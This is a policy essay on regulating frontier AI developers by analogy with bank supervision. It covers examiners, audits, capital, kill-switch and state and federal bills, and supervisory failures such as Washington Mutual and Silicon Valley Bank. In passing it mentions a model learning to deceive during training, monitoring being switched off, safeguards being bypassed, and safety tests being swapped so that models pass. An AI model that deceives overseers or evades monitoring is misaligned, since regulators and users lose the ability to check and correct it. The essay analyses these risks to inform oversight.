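A hospital that let an AI agent renew repeat prescriptions could do much of what a bank does for a refund agent. It could add the agent to an inventory, limit its access to the records of patients whose requests it is handling, require it to ask a pharmacist about certain drugs, and practise working without the agent for a day.

The hospital would need a different trigger for approval, though. A bank can require approval above a set amount, because a wrong £40 refund costs about £40. A drug's price doesn't indicate its danger, since a cheap blood thinner can kill a patient at the wrong dose. The hospital would have to rank drugs by the harm they can do, and it could not count on reversing a mistake.

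Another industry adopting the banking model would also need a supervisor. The largest American banks have examiners all year round, while accreditors typically visit an American hospital about once every three years. The companies that run the American power grid are better placed because they already have to meet reliability and cyber security standards, with penalties that can exceed $1 million a day. A regulator could extend those standards to cover AI agents without building a new system.

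Regulators' powers over suppliers would take longer to copy because they are incomplete even in finance. GAO first asked Congress in 2015 to consider letting the credit union regulator examine technology suppliers, and it had to repeat the request ten years later.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) are wary of regulating AI mainly through its users. They criticise a 2025 Texas bill that would have made companies write a risk plan and an impact assessment for any AI system that could materially affect someone's access to jobs or services. The bill covered even small decisions leading up to a larger one, so a firm that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, which helps decide who sees the advertisement. Banks' rules avoid some of this by letting a bank treat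 minor uses lightly, and a hospital would need the same freedom under similar rules.

Their other objection is more serious. If a model learns during training to deceive people, a hospital that rents it will probably not notice and cannot fix it, however carefully the hospital follows the rules. Only the developer can do much about that.

### What each part would need from an AI developer

| Part of bank regulation | What it needs in order to work | Do AI developers meet the condition? |
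|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A clear line around the licensed activity | Partly |
| Resident examiners | Few firms, full access and expert staff | There are few firms, but experts are scarce |
| Independent validation | Past outcomes to check predictions against | For common errors, but not for catastrophes |
| Named managers | Clear responsibilities and a known standard of care | The responsibilities, but not yet the standard |
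| Resilience testing | A safe state to return to | For outages, but not for stolen models |
| Designation of critical suppliers | Customers who depend on the supplier | Increasingly |
| Capital | Losses that fall on the firm and that it can estimate | Mostly not |

A banking licence works because the boundary is simple. A company that takes deposits from the public needs one. For AI, lawmakers have often tried to set the boundary by the computing power used to train a model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at coding and, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, almost certainly fell below the threshold. It is also unclear what computing to count, for example when a training run fails halfway and restarts, or when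 one model generates the data that another learns from.

Regulators can also revoke a bank's licence more easily than they could an AI developer's. American authorities can close a failing bank on a Friday and have another bank serve its depositors on Monday. If an AI developer lost its licence, its customers would have to find and test another model, and no regulator can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

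Resident examiners look more practical. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, and a supervisor would need only 120 people to place 15 examiners at each of eight firms. Examiners would need to be on site before a model's release, because it can become dangerous during training or while only the developer's staff are using it. But knowing what to look for would be harder than in banking, where examiners can compare a loan book with accounting rules and decades of defaults. Researchers still disagree about how to measure a model's tendency to deceive.

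Validation has a similar problem. A bank's validators can compare the 400 defaults a credit model predicted with the number that occurred, but no one has a record of AI catastrophes. Testing can make up for the missing record only when failures are fairly common. The disputes agent needed about 3,000 tests without a mistake to show an error rate below one in 1,000, and halving the tolerated rate doubles the number of tests needed. Suppose a model carries out 100 million tasks a day and a regulator would tolerate one dangerous failure a month. The failure rate would have to be below one in 3 billion, and showing that would take about 9 billion realistic tests without a failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that there is no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

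Naming a responsible manager is the easiest part of bank regulation to copy. A law could require each AI developer to tell a regulator who is responsible for security, testing and the decision to release a model. But British regulators judge a bank's manager by whether she took reasonable steps, and they can draw on years of cases and guidance to decide what is reasonable. A developer's manager could fairly say that nobody yet knows which steps are reasonable in AI development. Even so, being named would give her a reason to keep records and ask for test results before approving a release.

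Bank resilience rules might be a poor model for AI because they aim to keep critical services running, whereas the safest response to a dangerous model may be to stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). If banks ran payments on one of these systems, a financial regulator might ask the developer to guarantee continuity while an AI regulator asked for proof that it could cut the service off. The developer could satisfy both if its customers had already tested alternatives to its system. But resilience exercises would not help the developer recover a model that a thief had copied.

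Designating a developer as a critical supplier would address its customers' dependence on it, but a perfectly reliable model may still be dangerous.

### Why capital would not work the same way

Capital requirements are the part of bank regulation least suited to regulating AI more widely. Suppose a bank has £100 billion of loans, funded by £92 billion of deposits and £8 billion of shareholders' money. If £5 billion of the loans go bad, the shareholders bear the loss and the bank can still repay every depositor. Regulators can estimate how much capital is enough because banks have made and lost money on loans for centuries.

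The worst harm from an AI model would fall on people with no connection to its developer. Shareholders' money would compensate them only if the law made the developer pay, and only until the money ran out. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion can earn $20 billion by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the release would be very bad for society. But the shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $5 billion. They would expect to profit from the release even if the law held the developer liable for all the damage.

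The company would need to have about $2 trillion at stake before its shareholders hesitated. No plausible capital rule would require that much, and money cannot reverse deaths.

Nuclear power offers a partial answer. American operators must buy insurance and, after a serious accident, pay into a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the law caps operators' liability at that amount. A similar pool for AI developers would pay for moderate accidents. It might also give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety, since it would share the cost of their accidents. But regulators would have to prevent the largest harms, because they could not rely on anyone to cover the losses.

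### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would borrow from finance the principle that a company's own characteristics should determine whether a law applies to it, much as a bank's size determines which rules it faces. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration.

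The argument contrasts banks with drug makers. Once a pill has left the factory, little that the manufacturer does will make it more dangerous, so regulators can approve each drug separately. But a failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product risky. AI developers resemble banks in this respect. A safe model may become unsafe within a day because an employee steals a secret, someone switches off a monitoring system or an outsider finds a way past the safeguards. A law that covered only the properties of models would not address any of these risks.

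Regulating companies rather than individual models also avoids disputes about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models and combine them with other software. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a developer could report at regular intervals on its tests and any dangerous abilities it had found, and report major decisions in between. It would not matter legally whether a change amounted to a new model.

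They consider the objection that a developer could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. They reply convincingly that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, and that such tricks would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. They admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous systems that cost far less than $1 billion a year to build. Bank regulation has the same gap, since lending that moves to companies without a banking licence largely escapes it.

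Other lawmakers have not settled on what to cover. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that state and international rules for frontier AI largely agree on duties such as risk assessment but differ on what they govern. Ball and Ramakrishnan also leave open what the duties should be. Their examples range from disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face, so people who accept their whole argument could still disagree about whether an AI developer needs examiners stationed on site.

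### Three lines of defence inside a developer

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposes that AI developers copy the banks' three lines of defence, with research and product managers as the first line, a separate risk team as the second and internal auditors as the third. In 2022 neither the big technology companies nor the specialist AI laboratories appeared to have adopted the model, although all the big companies seemed to have internal auditors.

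In a 2021 survey of chief auditors in Austria, Germany and Switzerland that Schuett cites, 96% of those at financial institutions said they had adopted the three lines of defense model. But Schuett could find no good study of whether the model reduces risk. It became popular after the 2008 crisis, when regulators started recommending it, and their support is little evidence that it works.

Schuett reports several known weaknesses of the lines of defence. The first line often earns more by taking risks than by avoiding them. The risk team may be too close to the people it is supposed to challenge, know less than they do, and see only what they choose to show it. These weaknesses would be at least as serious at an AI developer racing its rivals. For example, a risk team might ask for three more weeks of testing, and the head of research might reply that a competitor will release its model in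 two. The lines of defence would determine who takes part in that discussion, but would not settle whether the testing goes ahead.

The model is still worth having because it costs a large developer little and gives outside examiners a contact who did not build the product. Schuett similarly argues that its critics have identified real shortcomings but have not discredited the whole idea.

### An international board for AI

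In a 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB). It would help national authorities and standard-setting bodies prevent AI crises or stop them from spreading across borders.

An international board for AI, like the Financial Stability Board (FSB) for finance, is appealing because a model released in one country reaches the rest within minutes. But when the G20 created the FSB in 2009, its members had been supervising banks for decades. The FSB can leave enforcement to them because they have examiners, legal powers and records to share. Most countries have no equivalent for AI developers, so a new board would have little to coordinate. It could start with something modest, such as a common format for reporting incidents.

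Rivalry between governments is another obstacle. China and the United States both belong to the FSB, and both lose money in a global banking crisis. They also share an interest in avoiding an AI disaster, but each may see the other's most capable models as a military threat and be reluctant to reveal much about its own. Countries would probably have to set up national supervisors first and coordinate them later, as they did with banks.

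### American measures in December 2026

American lawmakers have started to write several of these ideas into bills. Three serious federal proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Congress has passed none of them, but Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a state law in July.

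| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Discussion draft | Bill | Bill | Law; audits from 2028 |
| Who checks the developer | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | An auditor that the developer hires |
| Main control | Government safety standards | Approval before release | Evaluations, without binding federal standards | Annual audit |
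| Nearest equivalent in finance | Resident examiners | Approval of a single product | Outside validators | External auditors |

The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to bank supervision. Its evaluators would test models before the public or the developer's own staff could use them, which addresses the risk of regulators acting too late. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says the bill would also introduce civil penalties and emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The commerce secretary would get those powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. AI is advancing so quickly that evaluators might by then face models several generations newer than those the bill's sponsors had in mind.

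The draft would also let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation make developers set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and stick to them. Bank regulation offers a precedent. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it fixed its risk management. The cap lasted until June 2025. Compliance with a limit on capabilities would be harder to check, because capability has no agreed unit, whereas a bank's size is a single figure in its accounts. The draft would also permit limits on what goes into developing a model, such as computing power. Those would be easier to enforce, though better algorithms would gradually weaken them.

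Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This is a form of licensing, but it differs from a banking licence, which lets a bank make millions of loans without further approval. The bill is closer to drug regulation, an approach that Ball and Ramakrishnan think suits AI badly. In Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, written in September, he had praised the idea of truly independent monitors inside AI companies. Monitors who stayed after a model's release would fix many of the problems with one-off approval.

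The United States arguably has an informal version of this system already. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. A statute would be an improvement even for developers, because they could read the requirements in advance, as companies applying for a banking licence can.

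Illinois requires annual audits of frontier developers that had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes these as compliance audits. According to BillTrack50, a legislative database, the law also requires large developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks, and it sets rules on auditors' access and the publication of results. Such an audit can catch a developer that breaks its commitments, but it is much less useful if those commitments were too weak to begin with.

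That difference matters because developers can change their promises. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI and other groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. Banks are already regulated this way and cannot, for example, set their own minimum capital.

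The penalties in Illinois are small. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation, or 0.2% of revenue for a developer that only just crosses the revenue threshold, and $3 million for later ones. The threshold would also exempt a start-up from the audit if it spent $3 billion on training before selling anything, though Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it.

The audits also need qualified auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gave people in AI safety roughly a year and a half to build the expertise. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has since set an earlier deadline, giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Developers will have to hire from a very small field, and some may get auditors who are still working out what to check.

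### What happened when examiners were present

The record of bank supervision suggests that getting examiners into a company may be easier than getting them to act. Washington Mutual, a savings bank with $307 billion of assets, collapsed in September 2008 in what was then the largest bank failure in American history. A Senate investigation later found that its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies there between 2004 and 2008. The agency never took public enforcement action over the bank's lending. While house prices rose, the bank made money, and the agency's examiners had trouble persuading anyone that the loans were dangerous.

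The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank in April 2023, a month after the bank failed. The bank's assets had tripled between 2019 and 2021, to more than $211 billion. This growth moved it into a stricter category of supervision with a new team of examiners, who inherited the old team's favourable view of its management. In August 2022 they downgraded the bank and began to draft an informal order, which they had not issued when the bank failed seven months later. The review described a culture in which supervisors kept gathering evidence and looking for consensus when they needed to make the bank fix its problems.

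The bank's managers also changed the assumptions in its models when the models showed too much exposure to rising interest rates, which made the bank look safer but left much of the risk in place. An AI developer that designs its own safety tests could do the same, perhaps without meaning to, by replacing a test its model fails with one it passes.

Taking seven months to write an order would matter more at an AI developer, because a company that releases a new model every three months would release two more in that time. Examiners would also have a harder case to make than those at Washington Mutual, who could point to earlier housing busts.

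One remedy is to make action compulsory. Since 1991 American law has required supervisors to step in when a bank's capital falls below set levels. The rule did not help in either case, because capital falls only after a bank has recognised its losses, and both banks reported plenty of capital almost until they failed. A law on AI could tie compulsory action to earlier signs, such as a test result showing that a model can break into other companies' systems. In Hashim and colleagues' account, the SAFE draft would give the commerce secretary discretion to block an unacceptably dangerous model, but the Office of Thrift Supervision also had discretion to act and did not use it.

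These cases alone give too bleak a picture, because the public hears about the banks that fail but never about the failures that examiners prevented. In a 2020 study in the *Journal of Finance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser tried to correct for this by comparing the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get extra attention from supervisors, with similar banks in other districts that do not. The banks that got more attention held safer loans and had steadier results, yet they did not grow more slowly or earn less. This is good evidence that routine supervision reduces ordinary risks, but it provides little evidence about rare disasters, which are the main reason for wanting examiners at AI developers.

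### Would developers accept it?

In return for accepting supervision, banks get a licence to take deposits, deposit insurance that encourages customers to leave money with them, and access to emergency loans from the central bank. A bank that defied its supervisor would risk losing all of these. AI developers get no such benefits, so a critic could say that the comparison with banks fails.

Governments don't legally need to give an industry something like deposit insurance in order to regulate it closely. Airlines and drug makers have no deposit insurance, and governments regulate them closely because their products can kill people. Offering a benefit does help politically, since companies cooperate more readily with a system that gives them something. A government could offer AI companies a cap on liability, as it does to nuclear operators, or a single national rule in place of many state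 ones. The July version of the FRONTIER Act proposed uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three current federal proposals would override stronger state laws. States could still go further, but Congress would lose one of the few benefits it could offer companies in return for their cooperation.

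Some developers seem willing to accept regulation anyway. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. However, the law's maximum fine is only $3 million, so supporting it is weak evidence of how a developer would react to an examiner who could stop a release.

### Capture and the advantage of size

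Examiners who work beside the same bankers every day may come to see things their way. Relying on fees from the banks they supervise can make this worse for regulators. Washington Mutual's fees made up 12% to 15% of the Office of Thrift Supervision's revenue, and the agency's director called the bank a constituent. Congress abolished the agency after the 2008 financial crisis.

An AI supervisor would be more exposed to capture than a bank regulator in some respects. There are only five to ten firms at the frontier, so an evaluator who wanted a better-paid job would have few options besides the companies being evaluated. Some of bank regulators' defences would transfer easily. They rotate examiners between banks, and American law bars senior examiners from joining a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the regulator. Congress could also fund the supervisor from general taxation,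 so that it didn't depend on fees from companies.

Keeping the examiners at some distance from local politics may also help. In a 2014 study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Agarwal and colleagues compared federal and state supervisors who took turns examining the same American banks. The federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often. A state that hosts a large AI developer, and collects taxes from it and its staff, might be similarly lenient toward it.

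Companies can also influence the rules before supervision begins. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic then said it would revise the bill. The leak let critics respond in time. Bank supervision gives outsiders fewer such chances because its findings are confidential and its meetings are private, which is a good reason not to copy its secrecy in full.

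The opposite worry is that heavy rules would help the largest developers by keeping competitors out. Banking seems to offer only limited support for this. Americans opened more than 100 new banks in a typical year before 2008 and almost none in the years after 2010, when regulation became much stricter. But Adams and Gramlich, two Federal Reserve economists, estimated in 2016 that at least three quarters of the fall would have happened without any new rules, because low interest rates and a weak economy made new banks unprofitable.

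For AI, much depends on where the threshold is set. A full audit costing a hypothetical $5 million would take 0.5% of the budget of a developer that spent $1 billion a year, but half the budget of one that spent $10 million. A high spending threshold like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would exempt the smaller developer. For the larger one, the audit would cost little compared with computing power, the expense of which already keeps most competitors away from the frontier.
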